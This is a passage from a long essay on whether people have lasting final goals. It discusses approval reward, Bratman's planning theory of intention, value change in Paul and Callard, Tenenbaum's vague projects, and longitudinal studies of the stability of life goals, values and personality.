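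He then asks how a plan to be a doctor in fifteen years gets an 18-year-old to take a chemistry class. If the explanation is a high discount factor, that factor must be very close to 1, because a reinforcement learner makes choices far more often than once a year. To match a yearly factor of 0.95, a learner that made one choice a day would need a daily factor of about 0.99986, and one that made a choice every second would need a factor much closer still to 1.

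Byrnes's main objection is that the discount factor is irrelevant here. In the kind of reinforcement learning he has in mind, a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward. The 18-year-old has never been a doctor, so no reward from being one can have strengthened her habit of signing up for chemistry, whatever the value of γ.

Byrnes concludes that something must be motivating the 18-year-old now, and he claims that it is almost always what he calls *approval reward*. Suppose she and her friend Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. Her brain produces a reward if Zoe seems pleased and a penalty if Zoe seems displeased. The response then generalises to when Zoe is absent and she only imagines what Zoe would think. On this account, that is why people take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching. Byrnes thinks that approval reward probably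 fires thousands of times a day in most people.

Byrnes applies the idea to someone who saves money today to buy a car in three months. He thinks the pleasant aspects of saving are stronger than the unpleasant ones and begin at once, whereas the usual description is that she accepts something unpleasant now for a benefit later. She is proud of what she is doing, and she tells her friends about the plan and how it is going, or imagines telling them. If he is right, she may need little patience to keep saving. This could also help explain how people stick to plans despite present bias, since they feel the pride in the present too.

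All this is a hypothesis about the brain. Byrnes locates the source of approval reward in small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but describes those cell groups as hypothesised, and he says that researchers have not pinned down all the details of how it works in humans. The evidence he gives for its role in long-term plans comes from everyday life:

- People are suspicious of anyone who takes the first step of a long plan without any apparent social reward for it. His example is "earning to give", which means taking a better-paid job in order to donate the money. Most people, he says, assume that the person really wants the salary and the status.
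- Earning to give has become more common over the past decade, and he thinks this is probably because there is now a community that admires it.
- In fiction, it is mostly villains who make unconventional plans.
- An important part of getting someone to act with more initiative is letting her know that other people will approve.

These observations fit his account, but they also fit others. A community of donors also spreads the idea, gives advice and attracts people who already wanted to give. Suspicion of someone's motives may show only what people believe about motivation, which could be wrong. One reader objected that a concept broad enough to cover saving for a car could cover almost anything, and that it was unclear what the concept predicted that rival accounts did not. The same worry applies to Stigler and Becker's hidden stocks of skill.

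The argument about the future doctor also has a gap. It shows that she cannot have learned her motivation from being a doctor, but imagining the job might appeal to her now because she likes the idea of treating patients. Her feeling about a distant outcome would then be immediate without depending on approval. Byrnes needs further evidence that the feeling usually comes from other people's real or imagined opinions.

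Sociopaths might provide some evidence, because Byrnes thinks approval reward is very weak in them. If nearly all long-term plans depend on approval reward, people who have little of it should find such plans hard to start and keep up. Yet Byrnes says sociopaths are, in certain ways, more like the calculating planners he contrasts with ordinary people. If he is right, a human brain can start long-term plans in some other way, and the question is how often ordinary people do this.

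### What moves a person and what she wants

Suppose Byrnes is right about the mechanism, and Ana feels a little pride whenever she moves money into the deposit account. Her final goal could still be either long-term or short-term. She may want the house, and the pride may be what gets her to act on that today, in which case her goal is long-term. Or she may want approval for its own sake, and saving for a house may be a respectable way to get it. Her final goal would then be short-term, and she would reach it several times a week.

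The two readings predict the same behaviour as long as saving brings Ana her friends' approval. One way to tell them apart is to see what she does if her friends change their minds. Suppose they come to find home ownership dull and admire people who travel. If Ana wanted their approval, she should lose interest in the house and might start a travel fund. If she wanted the house, she should still want it and probably keep saving, though she might find it harder. Keeping the savings secret wouldn't be enough to tell the readings apart, because she could still imagine what her friends would think.

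Another test would be to offer Ana a shortcut that earns her no credit for discipline, such as an aunt selling her a suitable house cheaply. If Ana wants the house, she should accept at once, but if she mainly enjoys being a person who saves, she has less reason to be pleased.

If someone keeps working after approval has gone, that is good evidence that something else motivates them, though it could be habit. Giving up is harder to interpret. If the 18-year-old drops chemistry after her family stops admiring doctors, she may never have cared about medicine. Or she may still want to be a doctor but no longer feel any immediate motivation to open the textbook. It would help to know whether she is relieved to have stopped or keeps looking for a way back, such as a study group or a teacher who thinks she should continue.

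## The view that people commit to plans and revise their goals

On the third view, an 18-year-old often opens her chemistry textbook on a dull evening just because she has already decided to study medicine. She treats that decision as settled until something gives her reason to reconsider it. She doesn't first compare medicine with every other career, as a fixed-goal maximiser with unlimited time might, and she doesn't need a fresh reward for each page. When she does reconsider, she may change what she wants for its own sake as well as how she plans to get it.

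The view makes two claims, that people commit to plans and that they revise their goals, and either could be true without the other. Someone might keep to her plans and have the same goals all her life, or revise her deepest goals without ever planning more than a few days ahead.

### Deciding in advance

The claim about decisions comes mainly from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he rejects other philosophers' attempts to reduce an intention to a desire plus a belief, on the ground that "we are planning creatures". For example, Ana may prefer seeing a film on Friday to all her other options, and believe that she can go, without having decided to. Once she decides, she stops comparing ways to spend Friday and starts looking for a babysitter.

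In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives the example of his own plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial because he hasn't yet decided how to get to the airport, and he must do so in time. He rules out an afternoon limousine because he has also planned to meet an old friend that afternoon. That leaves a cab and a bus, which he compares on speed, convenience and cost. The standard model describes this comparison well enough, but his earlier decisions had already given him the problem of getting to the airport and excluded the limousine as a solution.

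Bratman gives two reasons why people plan ahead instead of deciding when the time comes. Deliberation takes time and other resources, which may be scarce when people have to act. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. For example, Bratman's wife can arrange to meet him only if he has already decided when he is coming.

Committing to some decisions early can make planning much easier. If Ana has ten yes-or-no questions to settle about next month, such as whether to work on Saturdays, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers. If she settles four now and treats them as fixed, only 64 combinations remain. She may miss the best of the 1,024, but she has far fewer to compare and keep in mind.

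The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for a related way of saving effort. A satisficer decides what would be good enough and searches only until she finds it. Ana might want a two-bedroom flat within forty minutes of work, and take the fourth one she sees even though the ninth would have been better. Her intention to live there then keeps her from searching again. If she kept reading listings every evening after signing the lease, she would lose most of the time she had saved.

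### When to reconsider

Plans would be little use if people constantly reconsidered them, but never reconsidering them would lead to avoidable problems. Bratman thinks that whether someone should reconsider a plan depends on what she has learned. She has to if she now believes she can't do what she planned, but she doesn't need to if she has only found another reason in favour of it. Cases in between are harder. For example, someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert might find on arrival that the tickets cost more than she expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby.

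Bratman asks whether a person who already has a plan would change her mind if she reconsidered, and whether the gain would outweigh the effort of reconsidering. Suppose Ana plans to see a play but would get 3 more units of utility from hearing a quartet. To reconsider, she would have to phone the friend who is meeting her and find out whether the babysitter can stay later, which would lower her utility by 5 units. She does better to see the play, even though she would have chosen the quartet if she had no plan yet. If she would get 8 more units from the quartet than from the play, she should switch.

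Ana can't do this calculation every time, because doing it is already a way of reconsidering. Bratman says people mostly rely on habits they don't deliberate about. He judges a habit by its expected long-run effect on getting people what they rationally want, so someone with a good habit may still miss some opportunities. The habit may also make Ana more reliable. Her friends will be readier to arrange lunch with her if she rarely cancels, and she can justify sacrifices at the start of a long project if she knows she won't drop it at the first excuse.

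He adds, however, that Ana should reconsider her plan if it is obvious to her that changing it would be better, even allowing for the drawbacks, and she has no special reason to distrust her own judgement. His position is therefore much less strict than a rule of always finishing what one starts. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, thinks the position still needs a supplement, which he calls plasticity, mainly for cases in which people abandon a plan without reconsidering it.

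### Asking why and asking how

Psychologists have a similar picture of how plans fit together. In *On the self-regulation of behavior* (1998), Charles Carver and Michael Scheier model people's goals as a hierarchy. Asking why someone is doing something moves up the hierarchy, and asking how she will do it moves down. Ana's answers to "why" lead from the deposit to the house and on to being a good parent. Her answers to "how" lead back down from there to tapping a button on her phone to move $200 into savings.

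The regress argument is about the top of this hierarchy, and Byrnes's account of immediate rewards is about what moves people at the bottom. Carver and Scheier connect the levels through feedback. A person compares her situation with her goal and acts to reduce the difference, much as a thermostat does with temperature. Whether she keeps trying depends partly on whether she expects to succeed. If Ana's savings are $1,000 behind, she may work extra shifts. If house prices double, she may give up on buying and look for a long lease, which would also let her child grow up in one place.

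A hierarchy can describe Ana's goals at a given time whichever of the three views is true. When she answers "why", she might be reporting goals that have guided her for years, or she might be making them up when asked, much as people in the anchoring experiments seemed to make up a price for a keyboard. If she looks for another route, such as the lease, when the first one fails, that is better evidence of a lasting goal than her answers are, as with the student who drops chemistry.

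### How final goals change

So far, Ana has changed only her means. Someone who believes that goals last can accept that and most of what Bratman says. The disagreement is about whether people's highest-level goals also change, and whether people can have reasons for changing them.

Henry Richardson, a philosopher who writes about practical reasoning, argues that people can reason about final goals by making them more specific. Ana, who has the vague goal of being a good parent, might come to think that, for her, it means being at home for dinner, even if she has to live in a smaller house. She now sees being at home as part of being a good parent, rather than as a means to it in the way that saving is a means of buying a house. She can test the more specific goal by how well it fits with the other things she cares about, and change it if it fits poorly. This makes stability harder to measure.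 If Ana says at thirty and at fifty that she wants to be a good parent, but means dinner at home by it at thirty and not interfering at fifty, a questionnaire would record no change.

L. A. Paul, another philosopher, considers experiences that change what a person values, such as having a child. Before becoming a parent, Ana might score life with a child at 4 and life without children at 7. As a parent, she might score them at 9 and 3. She should have a child only if she decides by the later scores. The standard model has one function u, so it gives her no way to choose between the two sets of scores. Paul adds that Ana can't predict the later scores, because she can't know what being a parent will be like for her until she is one.

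The philosopher Agnes Callard treats the kind of change in Paul's example as gradual, though the example can make it sound like a single leap. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, she rejects the assumption that people deliberating about such a change simply decide to be changed and then let the change take its course. Thomason's *Aspiration*, a review of the same book, explains that on Callard's account people who decide to become parents imagine parenthood, try to learn about it and spend time around children, sometimes by fits and starts. They decide to go ahead partway through this change.

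Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, asks how anyone could bring about such a change for a reason. She adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson, who also wrote about Episodic lives:

1. Suppose that a person's new value follows from values she already has. Then she is only working out what she was already committed to.
2. Suppose instead that it doesn't follow from them. Then she had no reason to acquire it, and the change merely happened to her.
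3. Either way, she has not given herself a new value.

Joining a gym fits the first case. If Ana trains herself to enjoy exercise because she values her health, her original concern for health explains the new liking. Learning to love classical music may be different. A beginner has some sense that the music is worth caring about, but she can't yet say why, and it often bores her. Callard thinks she acts on a *proleptic* reason. Part of this reason appeals to her now, but she will fully understand the rest only if she becomes the person she is trying to be. We have to judge whether her efforts are succeeding by the values of that later self. Callard thinks this avoids the dilemma, because the earlier self no longer has to supply the standard. Callard adds that the future doesn't have to cause the past, since the learner's present desires can still cause her actions.

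For Stigler and Becker, by contrast, the beginner's taste for music never changes. Both accounts predict that she will probably listen more as she learns. But in the first few months, Stigler and Becker's beginner is investing in something she already wants, while Callard's is still finding out what there is to want in music. A sceptic could say that Callard doesn't need a new kind of reason, because ordinary curiosity, or trust in friends who love music, would be enough to make someone enrol. That plausibly explains the first lesson, but it explains less well why the student is dissatisfied with herself, rather than with the composer, when she doesn't enjoy a piece.

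These accounts show how people could change their final goals without being confused or manipulated, but they don't measure how often people do. Someone could also defend lasting goals by saying that Ana always wanted a fulfilling life and has only learned what it involves. But that goal, like Aristotle's "happiness", is too general to be very informative.

### A novel that no single day requires

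The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum thinks that most theories of rational choice go wrong by judging people one moment at a time. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, gives the example of writing a novel. Suppose Ana wants to write about 80,000 words in about two years. At 300 words an evening, she needs 267 evenings out of 730. On any particular evening she would rather watch television, and taking that one evening off makes no difference to whether she finishes. If she always acts on that preference, she will never finish the novel, even though each evening she would rather write than never finish it.

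If the length of the novel, the deadline and Ana's writing speed were all fixed, there would be a last evening on which she could start. She would have 463 evenings to spare, and after using them up she would have to write on every one that remained. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a commuter who needs milk and passes seven shops on the way home. He can ignore the first six, but then he has to stop at the seventh. They think writing a book is different, because it is vague how good the book must be and how long it may take. Ana could finish a day later, or with 300 fewer words, and still have written her novel.

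Tenenbaum concludes that a goal like this gives Ana a permission and a requirement. She may write on any evening, even though she would prefer to do something else, and she must do so often enough over the two years. If she never does, she has been irrational over the whole period but not on any one evening. An hourly log of her life might therefore contain no mistake even if she was failing for years at something she cared about. She could also watch a lot of television during those years and still finish the novel.

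People manage long, open-ended goals, such as writing a novel, by adopting what Tenenbaum calls intermediate policies, such as writing 2,000 words a week. A strict policy makes the writer less likely to neglect the novel, but it also means staying indoors to write on a beautiful day. Tenenbaum thinks that people procrastinate partly because of the structure of these goals, and not only because they discount the future. If he is right, even someone who does not discount the future at all (a discount factor of 1) could put off a novel for years.

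### Is planning just maximising with limited time?

An economist could accept nearly all of this and still deny that it needs a new theory. Thinking takes time and effort, so an agent who wants the highest expected utility should do less of it. She should make some decisions early, keep to them when reopening them isn't worth the trouble, and accept a good enough flat when further searching would take more effort than it was worth. On this objection, planning and satisficing are how an agent with limited time and memory maximises expected utility.

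Bratman concedes part of this. He assumes that practical rationality is ultimately about satisfying rational desires, and he justifies habits of planning by their results. But he denies that these habits are useful only because they save time and effort in thinking. A person also gains from being predictable to others and to herself. Even if Ana could reconsider her lunch appointments instantly and effortlessly, her friends would be less willing to make them if she cancelled whenever something slightly better turned up. A determined maximiser can count those benefits as well, so this reply mostly adds benefits to the calculation rather than refuting the objection.

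Tenenbaum's more radical reply defends satisficing by appealing to the structure of people's goals rather than the limits of their minds. If no combination of novel-writing and television is best, no amount of computing power would find the best one. He and Raffman make the case with a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A woman wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock, and each time she turns it up by an imperceptible amount she receives $100,000. She can never turn it down again. Each increase seems worth taking, but if she takes them all, she ends up in so much pain that she would return the money to be free of it. According to White (2017), the usual solution is to adopt a reasonable plan at the outset for when to stop, and stick to it. White considers both this solution and Tenenbaum and Raffman's incomplete.

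Maximisers answer that tiny differences still count. In one solution Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, the woman first tries the settings in various orders and describes how each one feels. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next 96% of the time. The next setting is then slightly more painful on average, and at some point another $100,000 is no longer worth it. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) applies the same reasoning to the book. Every improvement in quality and every reduction in time spent is worth something to the writer, so she is trading off two graded goals rather than pursuing one vague goal.

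Tenenbaum and Raffman respond with the example of a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Her choices are all identical, so there is no point at which the next cigarette stops being worthwhile. A strict maximiser can say either that all of the cigarettes are worth the risk or that none are, but many smokers would say they hold neither view.

The blog post is right that people usually want a better book, not just one that meets a minimum standard. But it also allows that quality and time may not be precisely comparable. If they aren't, Ana has no exact rate of exchange between them, and the maximiser can't calculate a best number of evenings. So the planners' reply seems to depend less on vague words like "good enough" than on whether people have definite rates at which they would trade one thing they want for another.

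Supporters of this view also disagree with each other. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, a blog version of part of his argument, Tenenbaum agrees with Bratman that the desires and preferences a person has at a given moment can't account for long projects, but he doesn't think adding another mental state, intention, solves the problem. In his view, someone writing a novel over two years is already engaged in one long action, which guides the smaller ones.

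These disputes matter most for describing people when reconsidering a plan takes little effort and nobody else is relying on it. In those cases, a maximiser with limited time should switch plans for a small gain, but a person with a general habit of leaving decisions alone may not. Experiments on commitment can look for this difference.

### Can a decision create a reason?

If a decision affects what a person should do, a natural explanation is that it gives her a reason to carry it out, but this would allow a mistaken decision to become correct just because she made it. Suppose Ana is choosing a career at nineteen. Her reasons for nursing add up to 10 and her reasons for becoming a dental technician add up to 9, but she carelessly decides to become a dental technician. If her decision adds 2 to the 9, she now has more reason to become a dental technician than a nurse. The Stanford Encyclopedia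 of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) calls this an illicit form of bootstrapping.

Bratman agrees that decisions don't add weight in this way. They provide what he calls framework reasons, which affect what the person deliberates about. Once Ana has decided on dentistry, she needs to work out which course to take and how to pay for it, and she stops considering jobs that would clash with that decision. These reasons have force because a general practice of planning helps people get what they rationally want.

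The encyclopedia sets out a dilemma for this answer. If the benefits of the general practice give Ana a reason to carry out each particular plan, then even her careless decision gave her a reason to act on it. If they don't, she has good grounds for a habit that sometimes makes her act irrationally. Bratman's limit on obvious cases helps somewhat, since she need not follow a plan that she can plainly see is a mistake.

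That limit can be a disadvantage, as Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows. A billionaire offers Ana a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make her ill but won't kill her, and she will know by morning whether she has the money. When the afternoon comes, drinking can only hurt her. The philosopher Edward McClennen thinks that she should be resolute and drink it, because people with a policy of carrying out such plans get the million. Bratman thinks that she should not, because by then she would clearly do better to abandon the plan. But if she can foresee this at midnight, she may be unable to form the intention, in which case she won't get the money. Bratman conjectures that McClennen's firmer policy might suit an artificial planner, because its designers can choose whatever works best in the long run, whereas a person has to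 justify to herself both the policy and the act in front of her.

More recently, Bratman has adopted the idea that rationality forbids certain combinations of attitudes. For example, Ana should not intend to become a dental technician and believe that she must enrol to do so, yet not intend to enrol. She can resolve this by enrolling or by giving up dentistry, so her careless decision gives her no reason to go through with it. Bratman also argues that this kind of coherence is part of governing one's own life, which has value apart from its results. Some philosophers reply that coherence requirements are a myth and that there are only reasons for particular actions. Even if those critics are right, people might still behave as Bratman describes, since a habit can be widespread without being rational.

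### Where the three views disagree

Cautious versions of all three views could be consistent with most of what Ana does, particularly when a lasting goal, an immediate reward and an existing plan all favour the same action. The views lead to different expectations when the goal, reward and plan favour different actions.

| | People have lasting final goals | People mostly pursue short-term aims | People commit to plans and revise their goals |
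|---|---|---|---|
| **Do goals last?** | Final goals last for decades, and people mainly change their means | Specific aims change with the situation, though general likings may last | Goals often last for years, but people make them more specific or replace them for reasons |
| **How far ahead do people plan?** | As far as their final goals reach, for example through retirement | Usually only as far as the next reward | In outline for years ahead, and in detail only for the near future |
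| **How firmly do people persist?** | They keep the goal but drop a means when they learn of a better one | They persist while the activity brings some immediate reward, such as approval | They persist past the point at which a fresh comparison would favour switching, and stop when the case for change is clear |
| **Do choices serve distant ends?** | Yes, even when there is no immediate reward | Mainly when an immediate reward favours the same choice | Yes, while people are carrying out a plan, and less reliably when they have none |

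## Do people's values and life goals last?

If people have lasting final goals, someone who cares a great deal about family life at twenty should still care about it at forty, whereas if people revise their final goals, quite a few should have changed their minds by then. Psychologists test this by asking the same people the same questions years apart, usually to rate how important some broad aim is to them. The answers provide evidence about stability but little about horizon, and how stable the goals appear depends heavily on what one counts as staying the same.

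### Two measures of stability

Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at two times, which shows whether those who scored higher than others still do. Mean-level change is the change over time in the group's average score. Suppose that three people rate the importance of a successful career from 1 to 5:

| | Age 20 | Age 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Beth | 5 | 3 |
| Carlos | 4 | 2 |
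| Dina | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 2 |

To find the correlation, we subtract the average at each age from each person's rating, which gives +1, 0 and −1 at both ages. We multiply each person's two results and add the products, which gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. We then divide by √(2 × 2) = 2, where each 2 under the root is the sum of the squared differences at one age. The correlation is 1, the highest possible, although every rating fell by two points. If the three had instead given ratings of 3, 4 and 5 at forty, the average would still be 4, but the correlation would be −1.

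A correlation also can't show the stability of goals that everyone shares. If all three rated their children's welfare at 5 both times, none of them would have changed, but the correlation couldn't be calculated because it depends on differences between people. Some of the most lasting human goals may be shared in this way.

### Berkeley students from 18 to 40

*Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals From College to Midlife* (Atherton et al., 2020) followed students who entered the University of California, Berkeley, in 1992. In their first week, 508 students filled in a questionnaire. The researchers surveyed them again at the end of the first semester and at the end of each of the four college years. Between 2013 and 2016, when they were about 40, 251 answered once more. Each time, they rated 23 to 25 life goals from 1 (not important to me) to 5 (very important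 to me). The researchers grouped the goals into seven domains.

| Domain | Example of a goal | Correlation, age 18 to 22 | Correlation, age 22 to 40 | Correlation, age 18 to 40 | Change in average, age 18 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | Taking part in religious activities | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.63 | −0.19 |
| Family and relationships | Having children | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Aesthetic | Being an accomplished musician | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 | −0.38 |
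| Political | Being influential in public affairs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | −0.40 |
| Social | Helping others in need | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.08 |
| Hedonistic | Having an exciting lifestyle | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.41 | −0.14 |
| Economic | Having a high-status career | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| Average | | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

The last column is in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's ratings were spread. The correlations are corrected for measurement error. People answer such questions a little differently from day to day, which lowers the correlation even if nothing important has changed, so the researchers estimated what it would be without this noise.

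If scores follow a bell curve, an average correlation of 0.49 means that a student in the upper half of the group at 18 had about a 66% chance of being there at 40, compared with 50% if the two scores were unrelated. The chance was about 72% for religious goals and 62% for economic goals. Atherton and her colleagues call this consistency remarkable, which seems fair over 22 years that included most people's first jobs, marriages and children, though about a third of the students moved to the other half of the group.

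Differences between people's goals persist more than the correlations over shorter intervals would suggest. If knowing people's goals at 18 didn't help predict their goals at 40 once their goals at 22 were known, the correlation from 18 to 40 would be the product of the correlations for the two shorter intervals. For family goals, that product is 0.58 × 0.68 = 0.39, but the actual correlation is 0.58. Across the seven domains, the products average 0.35 and the actual correlations 0.49. The gap is small for economic goals, with a product of 0.33 and an actual correlation of 0.36. One explanation for the gaps is that people have lasting inclinations that they drift away from and return to.

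The average importance of every domain fell, though mostly only slightly. The researchers suggest that 18-year-olds endorse more goals than anyone could pursue, and later narrow them down. By 40, people may also have achieved a goal or concluded that it is no longer possible. A woman with three children might rate "having children" lower than she did at 18 because she has already achieved that goal, not because she cares less about her family.

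People did not seem to be swapping old goals for new ones. Where declines in two domains were reliably related, people who lowered one goal more also tended to lower the other more. The researchers also estimated a trend for each person. In five of the seven domains, at least 90% of these trends were downward, including 100% for hedonistic goals. These percentages seem too high given the small changes in the averages. If the average fell by 0.14 standard deviations and scores at 18 and 40 had a correlation of 0.41, we would expect only about 55% of people to score lower at 40 than at 18. Models of this kind tend to pull each person's estimated trend towards the group's, so the percentages are weak evidence about individuals.

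About half of the original students did not take part at 40. At 18, those who later took part had rated political goals (2.77 against 2.99) and family goals (4.27 against 4.43) slightly lower than those who did not. The two groups did not differ reliably in the other five domains or in personality, but their lives may still have diverged after 18. People who had changed course several times might have been harder to trace or less keen to answer. If the correlation among the missing half were only 0.2, for example, the figure for all 508 would be about 0.34 instead of 0.49. The participants also all went to one selective university, and those who answered at 40 had a median salary of $97,000. People with less money might have had to give up more of their goals.

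### Teenagers in Iceland

Sutu, Hoff and colleagues (2024), in *Life goal development, educational attainment, and occupational outcomes*, followed two representative samples of Icelandic youth, with 485 and 1,339 people, for 12 years from adolescence into young adulthood. These samples were less narrow than the Berkeley one. The researchers describe the rank-order stability of participants' life goals as relatively high. As at Berkeley, most goals became less important, except those related to family and community. *Life Goals and Their Changes Drive Success*, a University of Houston news article by Fickman, gives being close to relatives and having good friendships as examples of these exceptions.

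Sutu and colleagues also report relatively high profile stability, which compares a person's goals with her own earlier ones. If a teenager ranks friends above money and money above fame, her profile is stable if she ranks them the same way 12 years later, even if she then rates all three lower. This measure is closer to what the standard model requires than a correlation across people or an average, because choices in that model depend on the relative sizes of the weights a person puts on her goals. If all her weights halved, she would make the same choices as before.

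Teenagers who rated education and prestige as more important also tended to have more education, higher incomes and more prestigious jobs 12 years later. Changes in these goals over that time predicted how people did too. If the teenagers had simply made up their ratings on the spot, as people may do when pricing a keyboard, the ratings would probably not have predicted income over a decade later. But ambitious teenagers may have had other advantages, so their goals may not have caused their success.

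### Values in Germany

Values are more abstract than life goals, and most psychologists' hierarchies place them higher. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) sorts values into four groups proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The groups are self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature), self-enhancement (success and power), openness to change (novelty, pleasure and creativity) and conservation (security, order and tradition). The researchers used two panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly.

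| | Panel of peace activists and sympathisers | German Socio-Economic Panel |
|---|---|---|
| People | 242 | 7,833 |
| Years | 1999 to 2017 | 1990 to 2016 |
| Average age at start and end | 28 and 46 | 21 and 45 |
| Gap between surveys | About 3½ years | 2 to 9 years |
| Correlation from one survey to the next | 0.48 to 0.69 | 0.32 to 0.72 |
| Share of variation due to lasting differences between people | 55% to 58% | 45% to 50% |

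The correlations are between successive surveys, so they aren't directly comparable with the Berkeley figures, which cover 22 years. The lowest, 0.32, was for self-transcendence across the longest gap between surveys, from 1995 to 2004. Only 22% of people in the second panel gave answers spanning the whole period.

The last row is more informative about the long run. It compares how much people differ from one another with how much each person's answers vary over the years. In the activists' panel, a little over half the variation was between people. Smallenbroek and colleagues treat the rest as change within people and conclude that adults' values are not stable. Some of that remaining variation must be noise, because each value was the average of only two or three questions. Steady individual trends explained no more than about 5% of the variation in the activists' panel and 10% in the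 larger one. Most of the apparent change within a person may therefore be fluctuation around a fairly constant level, in which case a snapshot at any one time would exaggerate how much that person's values had changed.

Average values did shift, however. In the general population, openness to change fell by 0.43 points on a four-point scale over 26 years, both for people with higher education and those without. Among the activists, it fell by about 0.2 points on a nine-point scale during their thirties and returned to its old level by their mid-forties. Conservation rose in both panels, by about 0.5 points among the activists and about 0.4 in the general population.

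The activists and the larger panel were both scored on conservation, but they answered different questions. Activists rated social order, politeness and respect for tradition. The larger panel rated having a happy partnership and having children, which the researchers counted as conservation because they lay close to it in a statistical map of people's answers. So the rise among ordinary Germans between about 21 and 45 was in the importance of partners and children. At Berkeley, the importance of family goals fell slightly over much the same ages. But those goals also included harmonious family relationships and making one's parents proud, and the students' average started above 4 out of 5, which left little room for a rise. In any case, it would be wrong to conclude from the Berkeley study that people simply come to want everything less.

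Smallenbroek and colleagues also describe a study by Leijen and others that followed Dutch people aged 16 to 84 for 12 years. Members of every generation changed their values, but the youngest changed most. They came to care more about helping others and about security, and less about power and stimulation. They valued achievement and pleasure about as much as before.

*Life Goals Across Adulthood and Old Age* (Buchinger, 2023) used the same Socio-Economic Panel to examine nine life goals over periods of 13 to 30 years. The importance of career success and having children tended to change at the ages when society expects people to pursue them. Changes in less prescribed goals, such as self-fulfilment, were less tied to these ages. Age-related changes are a problem for a model with one constant utility function, unless that function gives goals different weights at different ages. An economist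 could build in those weights, but would have to specify in advance how they change with age.

Buchinger also looked at people who had rated having children as important between 18 and 30. Comparisons with similar people suggest that never having children left them with worse mental health and well-being in midlife. Childless people who let go of the goal in midlife did better. This suggests that the early ratings recorded something people really wanted, and that some of them benefited from revising it later. The view that people commit to plans and revise their goals predicts both. But someone who stops wanting children may still want what she thought they would bring, such as a close family, and may look for it among nieces or friends.

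### Interests, life stories and a recent Polish panel

Schultz, Connolly and colleagues (2017), in *Vocational interests across 20 years of adulthood*, followed people's interests in six kinds of work and found strong rank-order stability in all of them. On average, men became more interested in practical work and less in research, women became more interested in business and leadership, and both lost some interest in the arts. People who had been through upheavals at work, such as losing a job, changed more. An interest is a liking for an activity and not necessarily a goal, but stable interests may help explain why some career goals last.

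A drawback of ratings is that the researcher chooses what people rate. In *Agency and Communion in Brief Entire Life Narratives Across the Life Span*, people instead told the story of their whole life, and researchers scored the stories for themes of agency (such as achievement and independence) and communion (closeness to others). People who stressed either theme more than others did tended to do so again four and eight years later, and for communion the pattern held across 12 years. The correlations did not steadily shrink as the interval grew, which again fits the idea that people fluctuate around something lasting. But a person can retell the same kind of story out of habit, and someone who is Episodic, in Strawson's sense, might tell a life story only because a researcher asked.

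A recent, much shorter panel study looked directly at commitment. In *Identity development and the transition to adulthood under polycrisis*, Wendołowska, Sitnik-Warchulska and colleagues (2026) surveyed Polish people aged 18 to 29 in 2024 and again about a year later. Their questions included how far people had made definite choices about the direction of their lives and how much they identified with those choices. Rank-order stability was statistically significant, which means only that it was reliably above zero, and average changes were generally small. People under more stress at the start made fewer commitments a year later than their earlier answers predicted, and spent more time going over their options without settling on any. Only 831 of the 2,395 people in the first survey remained in the final sample, and those who were struggling most might have been less likely to return.

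### Are goals as stable as personality?

Personality is a useful comparison because people commonly think of it as lasting. Psychologists often describe it with five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Atherton and her colleagues measured these traits in the same Berkeley students, so differences between samples can't explain the result.

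| | Traits | Life goals |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation, age 18 to 22 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Average correlation, age 22 to 40 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Average correlation, age 18 to 40 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Largest change in an average, age 18 to 40 | +0.98 (conscientiousness) | −0.40 (political goals) |

The students' rank order was slightly less stable for goals than for traits, but their average goals changed less than their average traits. For example, average conscientiousness rose by almost a full standard deviation, while the correlation between students' earlier and later conscientiousness scores was 0.52.

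Other studies find a similar gap or none. Atherton and her colleagues cite a study by Lüdtke and others in which correlations over two years were 0.40 to 0.64 for life goals and 0.65 to 0.75 for traits. Hoff, Song and colleagues, in *Developmental Structure of Personality and Interests*, found that vocational interests and traits were about equally stable in 485 young Icelanders between the ages of 16 and 24.

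The stability of traits over decades is uncertain. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000) extrapolated from shorter studies to estimate a correlation of about 0.45 over 20 years. Bleidorn and colleagues (2022), who pooled newer results on 178,503 people, note that many of the studies behind such early estimates had small samples and covered only moderate periods. Damian and others followed people from age 16 to 66 and found an average correlation of 0.31 after correcting for measurement error. No comparable figure exists for life goals over fifty years, but if goals behave like traits, differences between people's goals at 16 would still weakly predict the differences at 66.

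Goals and traits also change together. In the Berkeley study, students whose conscientiousness rose more than other students' also tended to have family goals that rose more or fell less (a correlation of 0.53). Changes in openness and aesthetic goals had a correlation of 0.43. These correlations don't show which change came first, or whether something else, such as becoming a parent, caused both. But they suggest that the changes in goals are more than random noise in the answers, because noise would not correlate with changes in personality.

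### Forecasts and memories

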